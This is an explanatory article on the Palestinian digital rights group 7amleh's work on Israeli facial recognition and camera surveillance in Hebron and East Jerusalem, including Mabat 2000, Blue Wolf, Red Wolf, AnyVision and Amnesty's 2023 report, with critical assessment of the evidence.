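# 7amleh on Israeli Facial Recognition and Biometric Surveillance in the West Bank and East Jerusalem

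## 7amleh, the two cities and the technology

7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, is a Palestinian digital rights organisation. Since at least 2020 it has published research on how Israeli authorities use facial recognition and other biometric surveillance on Palestinians, and it has campaigned against the practice. Biometric data are measurements of the body that can identify a person, such as a fingerprint or a face template. Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a template and compares it with stored ones. Most of the argument concerns the Israeli-controlled part of Hebron, in the West Bank, where the army runs the systems, and East Jerusalem, where the police run them.

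### The organisation

Nadim Nashif, Laura Samara and Manar Ya'aqub founded 7amleh in 2013, according to the European Endowment for Democracy, which gave the group a grant in 2021. The name, pronounced "Hamleh", is Arabic for "campaign". Nashif had previously founded Baladna, an association for Arab youth, and the youth wing of the Balad political party, according to the profile *Nadim Nashif* by Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network. He was still executive director in September 2026, when 7amleh (2026) announced an award from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group. The Palestinian organisation falls under Israeli NGO law, and it discloses in *About Us*, as that law requires, that most of its money comes from "foreign governmental entities".

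7amleh began by teaching Palestinian groups to campaign on social media, Nashif told APC, an international network of digital rights organisations. It took up camera surveillance through its work on privacy and protest. In 2021, a year of demonstrations against the planned eviction of Palestinian families from the Jerusalem neighbourhood of Sheikh Jarrah, it published a study of surveillance in East Jerusalem, another on data protection and, with the British group Privacy International, a guide to surveillance at protests. Its work on cameras and social media overlaps, since someone who films a march and posts the video is exposed to both street cameras and whoever monitors the post. Most of its work still concerns online platforms. In its review of the first half of 2026, 7amleh (2026) listed a documentary on surveillance in East Jerusalem among many projects about Meta, online maps and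 payment services.

### H2 and East Jerusalem

Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization divided Hebron in January 1997. The agreement gave the Palestinian Authority control of 80 per cent of the city, called H1, and left Israel in control of the other 20 per cent, called H2, according to *The isolation of Palestinians in the Israeli-controlled area of Hebron city continues* (2017), by the UN humanitarian office, OCHA. H2 contains the Old City and the Israeli settlements. The Palestinian Authority received civil powers there over Palestinian residents only, while Israel kept control of security, according to *Playing the Security Card* (2019), a study by the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem.

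About 33,000 Palestinians and 800 to 850 settlers live in H2, but the Palestinian figure is uncertain. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Driven Out* gives 35,000, and OCHA gave more than 40,000 in 2017. In 2026 Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, announced changes to the civil side of the arrangement. The Foreign Ministry played them down, saying that the Hebron agreement still stood and that the security cabinet had decided to take over planning and construction in areas linked to settlers and Jewish sites, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Like walking into a cage’*.

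The army's cameras in H2 cluster around its checkpoints. At Checkpoint 56, the human rights organisation Amnesty International counted two turnstiles and at least 24 cameras on the outside, and residents told its researchers about a facial recognition system there called Red Wolf. According to Amnesty International's 2023 report *Automated Apartheid*, Palestinians are the only residents of H2 who have to use these checkpoints. Settlements also have cameras. Amnesty International's *Surveillance stifles activism* describes cameras on a settlement and a military base that both point at the office of a Palestinian activist group.

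East Jerusalem's legal position differs from that of the rest of the West Bank. Israel captured both in 1967 but annexed only East Jerusalem, a step that the UN Security Council declared "null and void" in Resolution 478. Most Palestinians there are permanent residents of Israel. They can draw social security and use municipal services, but they have neither Israeli citizenship nor an Israeli passport, and they can lose their residency. Israeli authorities revoked the residency of more than 14,500 of them between 1967 and 2016, according to *“Big Brother” in Jerusalem’s Old City* (2018). This study by Who Profits, a research centre that tracks companies' part in the Israeli occupation, is the fullest source on the cameras in Jerusalem.

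Israel's civilian police, not the army, have been in charge of public security in East Jerusalem since 1967. They run the main camera network, and the municipality has its own. The Ministry of Construction and Housing pays private firms to guard settlers in Palestinian neighbourhoods, and those firms also install cameras. One such network, on the Mount of Olives, had 136 cameras. Who Profits filed a freedom of information request asking which cameras in the Old City belonged to the police and which to private guards, but the police refused to answer.

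### How facial recognition works

The software first detects the face in an image, and usually rotates and scales it so that the eyes sit in a standard position. A neural network then converts the face into a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on many photographs until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The software then compares the new template with a stored one and computes a similarity score. If the score is above a set threshold, it reports a match.

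Somebody has to choose that threshold. Lowering it produces more false matches, in which the system mistakes a stranger for someone on file, but raising it makes the system miss more people who are on file. Poor light, a turned head or an old photograph makes both errors harder to avoid.

A false match rate matters more in one-to-many identification than in one-to-one verification. In verification, a person claims an identity, for instance by presenting a card, and the software compares the face with the single template linked to that card. In identification, the person has not claimed an identity, so the software compares the face with every template in a database to find out who the person is, and each comparison is another chance of error.

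A hypothetical example shows the size of the difference (the numbers are invented and describe no Israeli system). Suppose that a watch list holds 10,000 faces, that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, and that the cameras scan 5,000 people a day, none of them on the list. Then:

- one-to-many: 5,000 scans × 10,000 faces × 1/1,000,000 = about 50 false alerts a day
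- one-to-one: 5,000 scans × 1 record × 1/1,000,000 = 0.005 false alerts a day, or one every 200 days

The software is equally accurate in both lines. Suppose five of the 5,000 people are on the list and the system identifies all five. The police get about 55 alerts, and an officer who acts on all of them stops the wrong person ten times out of eleven. An operator who compares the two pictures before sending anyone will catch some of those errors, but this takes staff time. The error rate is also unlikely to be the same for everyone. 7amleh's position paper *Facial Recognition Technology & Palestinian Digital Rights* (2020) cites research in which such software misidentified ethnic minorities, people of colour and women more often than the rest of the population.

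More accurate software would address only part of 7amleh's objection, because a system that made no mistakes would track people even more reliably. A camera can capture a face from a distance without the person's knowledge, which is hard to do with a fingerprint, and people can't replace their faces as they would a stolen password.

### Mabat 2000

The police network in Jerusalem's Old City is called Mabat 2000. *Mabat* is Hebrew for "gaze" and also an acronym for "technological and surveillance center". The Israeli company C. Mer Group won the police's 1999 tender, and the system started operating in 2000. In 2016 C. Mer won a further ten-year contract, worth 30 million shekels (about $8 million), to upgrade and maintain the system. According to Who Profits, most of the software comes from C. Mer's subsidiary Athena, founded by a former head of the Mossad intelligence service.

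A reporter for *The Jerusalem Post* visited the control room in 2013. In *The eyes of the Old City*, Dorris describes sixteen staff at computers, each showing an illustrated map of the Old City with icons for the cameras. The police spokesman, Micky Rosenfeld, demonstrated the system by following a tourist through the market. He clicked on one icon and watched the man walk out of view, then clicked on the next camera and found him again. Rosenfeld said the system was useful because foot patrols cannot see rooftops or the far side of a building, courts accept the footage as evidence, and operators can direct officers during an attack, as they did in a fifteen-minute gun battle in 2007. The tracking was manual, and the account describes no facial recognition software.

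By the time Who Profits wrote about the room, it had 36 touch screens, twelve officers working round the clock, and a direct line to more than 800 police in the streets. The police claimed to see 95 per cent of the Old City's public space.

The promise of facial recognition in the Old City dates from July 2017. After two Israeli officers were killed, Israel put metal detectors, and then cameras, at the Al-Aqsa mosque compound. It removed both after Palestinians refused to pass them. The government then announced 100 million shekels for the Old City's surveillance system. Who Profits, citing Israeli press reports from that week, says the money was for facial recognition, technology to detect weapons, including concealed ones, and full profiles of people walking through the streets, among them "suspects from the West Bank". Amnesty International also dates the start of the upgrade to 2017 and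 says it included watch lists, which would make it a one-to-many system.

There is good evidence that Israel decided to buy facial recognition for the Old City, and the contractors certainly marketed it. Athena advertised it. Evron Systems, another Israeli supplier, claimed that its product could make 25 million facial comparisons a second, enough to search the hypothetical list of 10,000 in less than a thousandth of a second. Who Profits found one Evron camera, at the entrance to the Jewish Quarter, but the software that processes a camera's images can't be identified from the camera alone. There is much weaker evidence that facial recognition has been used. Who Profits has the announcement, the catalogues and interviews with residents who feel watched, but no case in which the police identified someone by a facial match. Who Profits and 7amleh both quote Gilad Erdan, then public security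 minister, in their accounts of Mabat 2000 as saying, "The algorithm leads you to suspect someone." The news story they both cite for the remark has a headline about monitoring social media, so it is weak evidence about cameras.

7amleh has given inconsistent dates for the facial recognition upgrade. In 2020 it followed Who Profits, often word for word, and dated the upgrade to 2017. Its *Intensification of Surveillance in East Jerusalem Since October 2023* (2024) says the "Mabat 2000 facial recognition system" had tracked Palestinian residents since the early 2000s. That date is right for the cameras, but for facial recognition it does not fit the control room of 2013 or the fact that the government was still announcing the purchase in 2017. The better date for the start of the upgrade is 2017.

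Sources also differ on the number of cameras. *Mabat 2000*, an entry in Jerusalem Story's online reference work on the city, has the highest count.

| Date of the figure | Cameras | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 320 | Old City | Dorris |
| 2018 | 400 | Old City without the Al-Aqsa compound | Who Profits |
| 2020 | 320 to 400 | Old City | 7amleh |
| 2020 | 1,000 | Municipal cameras in Jerusalem | Amnesty International |
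| 2022 | 400 | Old City | Amnesty International, from Who Profits |
| Undated, later | At least 1,000 | Mabat 2000 in the Old City and beyond | Jerusalem Story |

The footnotes for 7amleh's range lead to newspaper stories from 2013 and 2015, not to a new count. In 2016 the police announced a wider project, Mabat Jerusalem, to connect cameras across the city to one command centre. The cameras Who Profits lists for this project, from the light rail, main roads, the municipality, the Hebrew University and the housing ministry, add up to 968. Later writers may well have counted some of these as part of Mabat 2000, so the jump to 1,000 does not show that the number of cameras in the Old City more than doubled.

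### Permits and crossings

Most West Bank Palestinians need an Israeli permit to enter Israel or East Jerusalem, and permit holders generally carry a card linked to their biometric data. The card allows a gate at a crossing to check the holder's face against a single record, which is called one-to-one verification. Crossings between the West Bank and Israel had facial recognition by 2020, when 7amleh noted that the Israeli company AnyVision acknowledged supplying it there. A gate may also search the face against a wider database, depending on its software, but travellers cannot tell whether it does.

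### The legal test

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy. Human rights lawyers usually interpret this as a three-part test, which 7amleh adopted in its 2020 paper. An interference must be lawful, meaning that a law people can read authorises and limits it. It must be necessary, meaning that the state has a legitimate aim, such as preventing an attack, and could not achieve it by less intrusive means. It must also be proportionate, meaning that the harm to the people affected does not outweigh the gain. 7amleh also wants a judge to authorise any interference, a requirement Article 17 does not mention.

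The burden of proof is on the government. 7amleh concedes that a state with a legitimate aim and proper safeguards may sometimes carry out "quite intrusive surveillance". But it argues that bulk surveillance can fail the test even when it has a sound aim and a clear legal basis, because its effect on everyone it touches must be weighed against the threat. On that reading, a street camera that checks passers-by against a watch list is harder to defend than a card check at a gate. In the example above, the state would have to justify scanning all 5,000 passers-by, including the 4,950 or so who set off no alert.

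## 2020 to 2022: first demands, Jerusalem interviews and Blue Wolf

On 21 May 2020, 7amleh published *Facial Recognition Technology & Palestinian Digital Rights*, a position paper with 82 footnotes. 7amleh did no fieldwork for the paper, which draws mostly on Who Profits for its account of Jerusalem's cameras and on press reports for its account of the West Bank. 7amleh added a legal argument and a long list of demands.

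The paper objects to facial recognition because it misidentifies people from some groups and because it tracks people. More accurate software weakens the first objection but strengthens the second, so they need to be tested separately.

### How often the software is wrong

7amleh's evidence on misidentification dates from 2018 and 2019. The most substantial research behind it is a December 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which 7amleh cited through a *New York Times* story. NIST found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, though not in every product. In its press release, NIST (2019) added that the most equitable algorithms in one-to-many searches were also among the most accurate.

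The best facial recognition software is now very accurate. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, Patrick Grother (2026) described adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people, then searching it with ten algorithms using other photos of himself. His portrait came first in the results even when the search photo showed him in profile or in shadow, though the software failed on at least one picture. He listed the remaining causes of error as very poor images, ageing over many years, children and injuries. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts the error rate in NIST's tests at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions. It adds that accuracy is much lower, and harder to measure, on surveillance images of people who are not cooperating.

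False match rates still differ between groups. One of Grother's charts shows how often a single algorithm confused men aged 20 to 35 from 22 countries, at a threshold meant to produce one false match in about 33,000 comparisons. The algorithm confused two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, two born in Iran once in 11,000, two born in Iraq once in 6,000, and two born in Ghana once in 1,550. It hardly ever matched a man born in Poland with one born in Iraq. The chart has no Palestinians, and Iraq and Iran are the nearest countries on it.

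The error rate depends on who is in the database as well as on who is in front of the camera. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that the differences grow in one-to-many searches when both the database and the people searched include the affected group. This applies to an army that searches for Palestinian faces in a database of Palestinians, and its lists may be long. According to Solon's *Why did Microsoft fund an Israeli firm that surveils West Bank Palestinians?* (2019), the Harvard researcher Yael Berda estimated in 2007 that Israel wanted to monitor about 200,000 potential terrorists in the West Bank. At the Iraqi rate, comparing one man's face with those of 200,000 men of similar age and origin would produce about 33 false matches. To reduce these, an operator would have to set a much stricter threshold, and the system would then miss more of the people it was looking for.

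7amleh had no error rates for any Israeli system. Its objection about mistakes is still reasonable for street cameras, but it is weaker for a gate where people stand still and look into the lens. Its objection about tracking has become stronger since 2020.

### Microsoft and AnyVision

The paper's main case is AnyVision, an Israeli company that later renamed itself Oosto. It is now Metropolis, according to a notice on Oosto's *Ethics Update* page. Its product Better Tomorrow identifies people in live camera feeds and follows them between cameras. In December 2018 Microsoft published six principles for facial recognition, and promised in the sixth not to deploy it where it would put democratic freedoms at risk. Six months later Microsoft's venture capital arm, M12, invested in AnyVision, in a funding round that Solon puts at $74 million and 7amleh at $78 million. AnyVision agreed to follow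 the principles and gave Microsoft the right to audit it.

AnyVision acknowledged one project in the West Bank, at 27 checkpoints where Palestinian workers crossing into Israel put an ID card on a sensor and looked into a camera. The company said this made the queues much shorter. In October 2019 Solon reported for NBC News that, according to five sources, AnyVision's software also powered a secret military surveillance programme throughout the West Bank. One source said the programme was nicknamed "Google Ayosh", with "Ayosh" being an Israeli term for the territory and "Google" referring to the search for people. Google was not involved. NBC had also seen a photograph of AnyVision's team accepting Israel's top defence prize in 2018 for a classified project. At the presentation, the defence minister credited the unnamed winner with preventing "hundreds of terror attacks".

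Eylon Etshtein, AnyVision's chief executive, denied any knowledge of the programme and threatened to sue. The company then apologised for the outburst and said it could not speak for any country. A few days later, it denied having any project beyond the checkpoints it had already acknowledged.

Solon also reported that Israeli police had used AnyVision's software to track suspects through the streets of East Jerusalem, and she obtained a demonstration video that appears to show live feeds from the city. This is more direct evidence of facial recognition in Jerusalem than anything in Who Profits' study. AnyVision replied that the video did not reflect an "ongoing customer relationship" with the police, which does not rule out a past one.

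Nadim Nashif of 7amleh objected even to the use of facial recognition at checkpoints, which AnyVision acknowledged. He told Solon that it meant "more sustainability for the occupation", whereas Palestinians wanted to move without restriction. Shorter queues would not resolve his objection, because he opposes the checkpoints themselves. He also complained that companies such as Microsoft talked about human rights and then invested without checking thoroughly.

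Microsoft hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. In M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision*, published on 27 March 2020, the two companies said the available evidence "demonstrated" that AnyVision's technology did not power the alleged mass surveillance programme and never had, so Covington could not substantiate a breach of Microsoft's principles. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft to sell stake in Israeli company AnyVision* reports that the lawyers did confirm the technology was in use at border crossings. Microsoft sold its shares anyway and stopped making minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition, on the grounds that a minority investor has too little control over sensitive technology.

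"Demonstrated" is too strong, because although Covington had interviewed employees and outsiders and read company records, it acknowledged that "legal restrictions on the disclosure of sensitive information" had limited its review, as Windows Central's *Microsoft pulls out of AnyVision investment following surveillance controversy* reports. Solon's sources had described a classified project, which is the kind of thing such restrictions would hide, as 7amleh also noted. However, the sources were anonymous, and the prize certificate praised AnyVision's "technological superiority" without describing the technology. The audit neither confirmed nor refuted the NBC report, and AnyVision's part in a covert programme remains unproven.

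### What 7amleh asked for in 2020

The demands cover much more than facial recognition:

- Israel should remove all cameras from East Jerusalem, the West Bank and Gaza, and stop collecting, storing or transferring any data on Palestinians.
- It should halt all exports of surveillance technology until international safeguards exist, audit its surveillance companies, revoke the export licences of those that violate human rights, and disclose more about how they work with the army.
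- Other states should limit surveillance by law, give victims a remedy, and consult the public before they license exports.
- Technology companies should help to write standards based on human rights and submit to independent audits. They should also explain their systems to users and compensate people they harm.

The demands on Israel go further than the legal argument behind them. 7amleh concedes that intrusive surveillance is sometimes lawful, but a state that removed every camera and kept no data could hardly carry it out. Read literally, "any data" would also include the records Israel needs to pay social security to Palestinians in East Jerusalem.

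7amleh's demands on companies are milder. It does not ask them to stop making facial recognition, and it recommends Microsoft's handling of AnyVision as a good example of holding a partner to standards, while crediting activists and journalists with forcing the issue. But Microsoft's audit of AnyVision had just run into state secrecy. Independent audits of military suppliers would be of little use unless Israel first met 7amleh's demand for disclosure.

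### Thirty interviews in East Jerusalem

For *Intensification of Surveillance in East Jerusalem and Impact on Palestinian Residents’ Rights* (2021), 7amleh interviewed 30 East Jerusalem residents between July and October 2021. Residents reported more cameras and more digital monitoring since the violence of April and May. 7amleh concluded that surveillance had restricted their movement, intruded on their privacy and made them less free to express themselves online and offline. It also pointed out that Israel has comprehensive privacy legislation, yet the authorities impose security measures on East Jerusalem without consulting its residents.

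Interviews are a good way to learn how people react to being watched, because police records won't show that someone took a longer route home or decided not to post a comment. But residents can see only that a new camera has gone up, not whether its software recognises faces. The study is therefore better evidence for an increase in cameras than for the increase in biometric surveillance that 7amleh also announced. Interviews with 30 people also can't show how common an experience is in a population of several hundred thousand. When 7amleh studied the subject again in 2024, it combined 15 interviews with an online survey of 502 Palestinian Jerusalemites, though the results of such a survey still depend on who chooses to answer.

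### Blue Wolf and Wolf Pack

On 8 November 2021, the day 7amleh released the study, *The Washington Post* published accounts from soldiers who had used facial recognition on Palestinians in the West Bank. Six recently discharged soldiers had spoken to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group of army veterans that opposes the occupation, and the *Post* interviewed two of them itself. All were anonymous. Stars and Stripes (2021) reprinted the article. (It places Microsoft's exit from AnyVision in May 2021, but the joint statement is fourteen months older.)

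Blue Wolf, the system the soldiers described, is a smartphone app. A soldier on patrol photographs a Palestinian's face, and the app searches a database for a match, a process called one-to-many identification. If it finds a profile, the screen flashes yellow for detention, red for immediate arrest, or green to let the person pass. Five soldiers described these signals, and the *Post* obtained a screenshot. Soldiers also used the app to add new photographs to the database as they patrolled.

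That database is a reduced version of a larger one called Wolf Pack, according to a former soldier who had worked with it. Wolf Pack runs only on desktop computers in more secure places. It has profiles of virtually every Palestinian in the West Bank, with photographs, family history, education and a security rating. The soldier called it the army's "Facebook for Palestinians". Much of this description comes from one person, and nobody explained how the army decides on a rating. Facial recognition only finds the profile, so if the rating is wrong, the app can identify someone correctly and still prompt a soldier to make a wrongful arrest.

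In 2020 the army made a concerted effort to fill the database. One soldier's unit in Hebron had orders to take as many photographs as it could each week, during patrols that often lasted eight hours. Units competed for prizes such as a night off. Amnesty International UK later reported similar testimony from two soldiers who served in Hebron that year. They said the app generated rankings and commanders rewarded the battalion with the highest score.

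Reported quotas vary. Soldiers told the *Post* that units collected hundreds of photographs a week, and one said the target was at least 1,500. OECD's *Israeli Military Enforces AI Surveillance Quotas on Palestinians via 'Blue Wolf' System* (2022), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-written summary of a news story, gives a later quota of at least 50 Palestinians per shift. The two quotas are compatible, since 30 shifts at 50 each would make 1,500. The later one suggests that collection continued or resumed after late 2021, when a former soldier told the *Post* that it had slowed. The total is not publicly known, but the *Post* put it at well into the thousands, at a minimum.

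Children tended to pose for the pictures, while elderly people, especially women, often resisted. One soldier found it traumatic to photograph people by force. Facial recognition works much better on a picture taken at arm's length than on a frame from a street camera, so mistaken identity is probably a smaller problem with Blue Wolf than with rooftop cameras. Children are an exception because their faces change, and Grother lists them among the cases that the best algorithms still get wrong.

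The soldiers also described face-scanning cameras at checkpoints in Hebron that identified Palestinians before they showed their ID cards. They said a network of ordinary cameras, called Hebron Smart City, could sometimes see into homes. Yaser Abu Markhyah, a father of four in Hebron, said he no longer let his children play in front of the house. When his six-year-old daughter dropped a teaspoon from the roof, he said, soldiers soon arrived and told him he would be cited for throwing stones. A separate app, White Wolf, lets security volunteers in settlements scan the ID cards of Palestinians who come to work there.

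The army told the *Post* that "routine security operations" were part of the fight against terrorism and of efforts to improve the quality of life of Palestinians in the West Bank. It did not explain how Blue Wolf improves Palestinians' lives. It may have meant that a green signal saves people a longer check, but that would not explain the prizes. The army would not comment on its operational capabilities or on concerns about facial recognition. It had mentioned Blue Wolf in public once, in a June 2021 recruitment brochure in which it promised smart cameras that could detect the movement of wanted people. The soldiers said their superiors had presented the system as a powerful addition to Israel's defences against terrorism.

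7amleh put the *Post*'s story at the top of its weekly update, above its own study. In *Nowhere to hide*, written while she worked for 7amleh, Mona Shtaya (2022) treated the disclosures of 2020 and 2021 as evidence of a single policy. She argued that such surveillance leaves Palestinians constantly anxious and less willing to speak, and that it also has a commercial purpose. The AnyVision case offers some support for the commercial point. A former employee told Solon that executives regarded the West Bank as a testing ground, and Etshtein said that the company first "validated" its technology in Israel, although more than 95 per cent of its revenue now came from customers elsewhere.

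### The law of occupation

The army's appeal to security has some legal basis in the West Bank, where the Fourth Geneva Convention allows an occupying power to take "measures of control and security". 7amleh's 2020 paper relied on the right to privacy in Article 17 and did not examine how far that permission goes. Rohan Talbot's *Automating occupation* (2021) examines its limits. Its journal issue is dated August 2020, but the article appeared online on 18 November 2021, ten days after the Blue Wolf story. Talbot worked from the press investigations of 2019 and does not cite the *Post*.

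Talbot argues that the law of occupation is flexible but incomplete. It lets the occupier use surveillance and requires it to respect the population's interests, but defines those interests too loosely to show how to balance the two. He fills this gap with human rights law, which he argues applies at the same time. The International Court of Justice held in 2004 that the covenant containing Article 17 applies in the occupied territory, but Israel maintains that it does not. Talbot then applies the tests of legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality, interpreting them more generously to allow for an occupier's security needs. He still finds that what is known of Israel's facial recognition appears, at first sight, to fail them.

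The qualification "at first sight" matters because Israel might have unpublished evidence of prevented attacks. But the Blue Wolf testimony makes the army's position harder to defend. One former soldier and four residents said the army had told nobody in Hebron about the face-scanning cameras, which counts against legality. To show necessity, the army would have to explain why it could not protect people by less intrusive means than having soldiers compete to photograph as many Palestinians as possible, including children.

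Talbot also warns that even accurate facial recognition may let an occupier control people from a distance, with fewer troops on the street, making the occupation less visible and more durable. Nashif had made much the same objection to the checkpoints in 2019.

### The call for a global ban

By then 7amleh had joined a campaign that sought a ban on biometric surveillance instead of safeguards. In June 2021 it signed an open letter drafted by six organisations, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the digital rights group Access Now. More than 200 organisations and experts signed, according to Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance*.

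The signatories want to ban facial recognition and other remote biometric recognition wherever it enables mass surveillance or "discriminatory targeted surveillance". The ban would cover places open to the public and apply to companies as well as governments. People could still unlock their phones with their faces. The ban would almost certainly cover Blue Wolf, because soldiers use the app in the street to identify members of one population. It is less clear whether it would cover the card gates at crossings, since the traveller stands in front of the camera and the software may make only a one-to-one check.

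In 2020, 7amleh accepted that some intrusive surveillance could be lawful and asked companies for standards and audits. The letter's signatories hold that no technical or legal safeguard could fully remove the threat, so they would forbid these uses even with accurate software and a judge's approval. Their ban would apply everywhere, whereas 7amleh's demand to remove cameras covered only East Jerusalem, the West Bank and Gaza.

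The letter asks for less in another respect, because it would ban only recognition technology, while 7amleh wanted every camera in those places removed. The difference would matter to Abu Markhyah, because nothing in his account of the teaspoon suggests that the soldiers needed facial recognition. They apparently needed only a camera pointed at his roof, which the ban would leave in place.

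## 2023: Red Wolf and Amnesty's report

In May 2023 Amnesty International published *Automated Apartheid*, an 81-page report on which 7amleh had advised. Facial recognition at army checkpoints in Hebron had already been reported. B'Tselem noticed it at checkpoints around H2 in 2019, OCHA recorded it that year at six of the area's 21 permanently staffed checkpoints, and soldiers described it to *The Washington Post* in 2021. Amnesty's report added the system's name, Red Wolf, and an Israeli commander's account of what the soldier at the checkpoint sees and does.

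### How Red Wolf works

Amnesty International describes roughly five steps:

1. A Palestinian enters the checkpoint and waits in front of cameras, which photograph the face. The commander said there were about ten cameras inside.
2. The software searches its records for the face. The person has not shown a card, so this is one-to-many identification. The commander said the computer "already knows" people who pass often, and two residents said soldiers had identified them without seeing their papers.
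3. The result appears on the soldier's computer. The commander said a familiar person was "already lit green" before showing an ID. He mentioned no other colour. The yellow and red signals come from soldiers' accounts of Blue Wolf, the phone app, and Red Wolf may or may not have them.
4. If the system does not know the face, it stores the photograph, and the soldier can attach the person's ID to it. This also comes from the commander, whose battalion held a competition to see who could enter the most new names.
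5. The person goes through or stays behind the exit turnstile. Soldiers' testimony covers people whom the army wants to question or arrest. The claim that people are turned away because they are missing from the database comes from a resident.

The commander spoke to Breaking the Silence, an Israeli veterans' group. Two other soldiers who served in Hebron independently corroborated the account. Amnesty International says that witnesses came across Red Wolf in 2022 and that the commander and two officers whose testimony it used had served early that year, but its footnotes date the commander's testimony to 2020. Residents and aid workers said that in 2019 the army began summoning people in H2 to Checkpoint 56 to photograph them, and that those who refused lost access to their homes. The system may well be several years older than its public name, which does not appear in the quoted testimony.

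According to the commander, a soldier links a stored face to an ID so that the next search returns a name. This is simpler than training the algorithm, which is what Amnesty International says soldiers do, because it requires no change to the neural network. The process still means people can end up in the database just by walking to the shops.

Eyad, a resident of H2 whose name is a pseudonym, said soldiers could tell people "your name is not in the database" and stop them from going home. Amnesty International says in the report that the system "may" refuse an unknown face. *Israel using previously-unreported facial recognition system to 'automate apartheid' against Palestinians*, the press release for the report, says such people "will be denied passage". The press release's wording fits badly with the fourth step, in which soldiers add new people as they come through. The army closed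 most of H2 to everyone but registered residents in 2015, and the Tel Rumeida neighbourhood was still closed to others in 2022, so a soldier who tells someone that they are not registered may be consulting the list of residents. In that case, facial recognition would speed up the search, but the army could refuse the same person without it.

Five people told Amnesty International they suspected that facial recognition determined who could pass. Amnesty infers that the system could make these decisions without a human. But the commander said it was there "to help you as the soldier standing there". His account is good evidence that the army has automated identification, but not that it has automated the decision to let someone pass.

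The link between Red Wolf and Wolf Pack, the army's main database on West Bank Palestinians, is also an inference. Amnesty International sees a "high likelihood" of a connection because Red Wolf brings up similar information, and because Wolf Pack and the Blue Wolf photographs seem to be the army's main up-to-date sources. The press release instead cites "strong evidence" of a connection, and the report's legal chapter states as fact that Red Wolf takes data from Wolf Pack and sends data back. "High likelihood" is the right wording, because Red Wolf must get its information about whom the army wants to arrest from somewhere, but none of the soldiers quoted describes the connection.

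The link matters for accuracy as well as privacy. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. If Red Wolf searched only the 33,000 or so Palestinians in H2, it would return a wrong face about once in 30 scans. Searching all the roughly three million Palestinians in the West Bank would raise that to an average of about three wrong faces per scan, unless the army set a much stricter threshold.

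### The fieldwork

Amnesty International researchers interviewed 21 people in May and June 2022, seven in Hebron and 14 in East Jerusalem. They also walked through East Jerusalem with a 360-degree camera, from Sheikh Jarrah to Damascus Gate and then through the Old City, and estimated that there were one or two surveillance cameras every five metres. At that density, the two kilometres from Sheikh Jarrah to Damascus Gate would have 400 to 800 cameras. Amnesty International says the walks covered ten square kilometres, but two walks could not have recorded every camera in an area that large, so the estimate applies only to the streets on the route. The researchers did not survey Hebron this way because they feared for their safety.

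The best count of cameras comes from Silwan, a Palestinian neighbourhood south of the Old City. Ariel Caine, a researcher with a project at Tampere University in Finland, estimated that the number in Wadi Hilweh, a part of Silwan, increased about fourfold, from 60 in 2008 to 243 in December 2022. His colleagues walked the streets and photographed each camera they found. Jawad Siyam, who runs a community centre there, put the number at more than 500, but Caine's figure is better documented.

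None of these counts shows which cameras recognise faces. Volunteers for Amnesty International verified 39 videos of Israeli forces in East Jerusalem. In 15 of them, officers detained Palestinians and appeared to use technology to register, identify or record them. In one video, an officer with a tablet asks a man to take off his cap. She may have been about to scan his face, or she may have just been taking his picture.

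Amnesty International gives one case of identification by Mabat 2000, the police camera network. It says media reports from November 2022 describe the system identifying a 20-year-old engineering student as a suspect before he reached the Muslim Quarter. But the footnote cites a news story that Amnesty dates to November 2018, and Amnesty elsewhere cites the same story for a 2015 police statement. If the story is from 2015, it predates the facial recognition upgrade, and an operator may simply have spotted the student on a screen. The case is too uncertain to show that police have used facial recognition to identify anyone in the Old City.

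The interviews are stronger evidence of how people live with the cameras. Neda, a recent graduate, used to drink coffee at Damascus Gate every afternoon. She said going there now took a lot of effort and that she tried to "act normal" near police. A journalist said there had been fewer protests on the steps since the police built a watchtower and checkpoint there in 2018, except during the unrest of 2021. In Silwan, a woman called Sara said she had to be fully dressed to go near her own window until young men burned the cameras on a nearby pole. Her complaint, like Abu Markhyah's in Hebron, would apply to any camera, with or without facial recognition.

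Amnesty International decided at the start not to contact Israeli officials during its research because of the risk of leaks and the danger to its staff. It wrote to the Israeli government on 19 April 2023 and had received no answer when it published the report about two weeks later. That is a short time to answer questions about military systems, and Amnesty had given the two camera makers it contacted more than nine weeks. A longer deadline might not have helped, since the army had already refused to discuss its capabilities with the *Post* in 2021.

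### Hikvision and TKH Security

Amnesty International could not say with certainty which companies supply the facial recognition software. It did identify the manufacturers of some of the cameras in East Jerusalem as Hikvision, from China, and TKH Security, from the Netherlands.

Amnesty's researchers saw dozens of Hikvision cameras in the Old City, and the Tampere researchers recorded at least 37 in Silwan, some belonging to the police and some to settlers. They identified the models from pictures on Hikvision's website. According to the company's marketing, some can recognise faces on their own and others can work with separate facial recognition software. Hikvision advertises one model as having "human and vehicle classification", which distinguishes a person from a car but doesn't identify the person. Hikvision's Israeli distributor, HVI, claims to have more than 40 per cent of Israel's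 video surveillance market, so these cameras would be common in Jerusalem even if the police had no facial recognition.

The researchers found a TKH camera on police equipment near Damascus Gate. One of the two TKH models they identified is particularly suited to reading number plates. TKH's chief executive replied that the company had done no business with its Israeli distributor, Mal-Tech, since 28 August 2019. He added that TKH had no access to the cameras or their data and no "direct business relationship" with Israeli security forces. Mal-Tech had become the distributor in July 2017, so it could have sold the cameras between then and August 2019. TKH did not answer questions about indirect sales, its human rights checks, or why it had stopped working with Mal-Tech. Hikvision and the two distributors did not reply.

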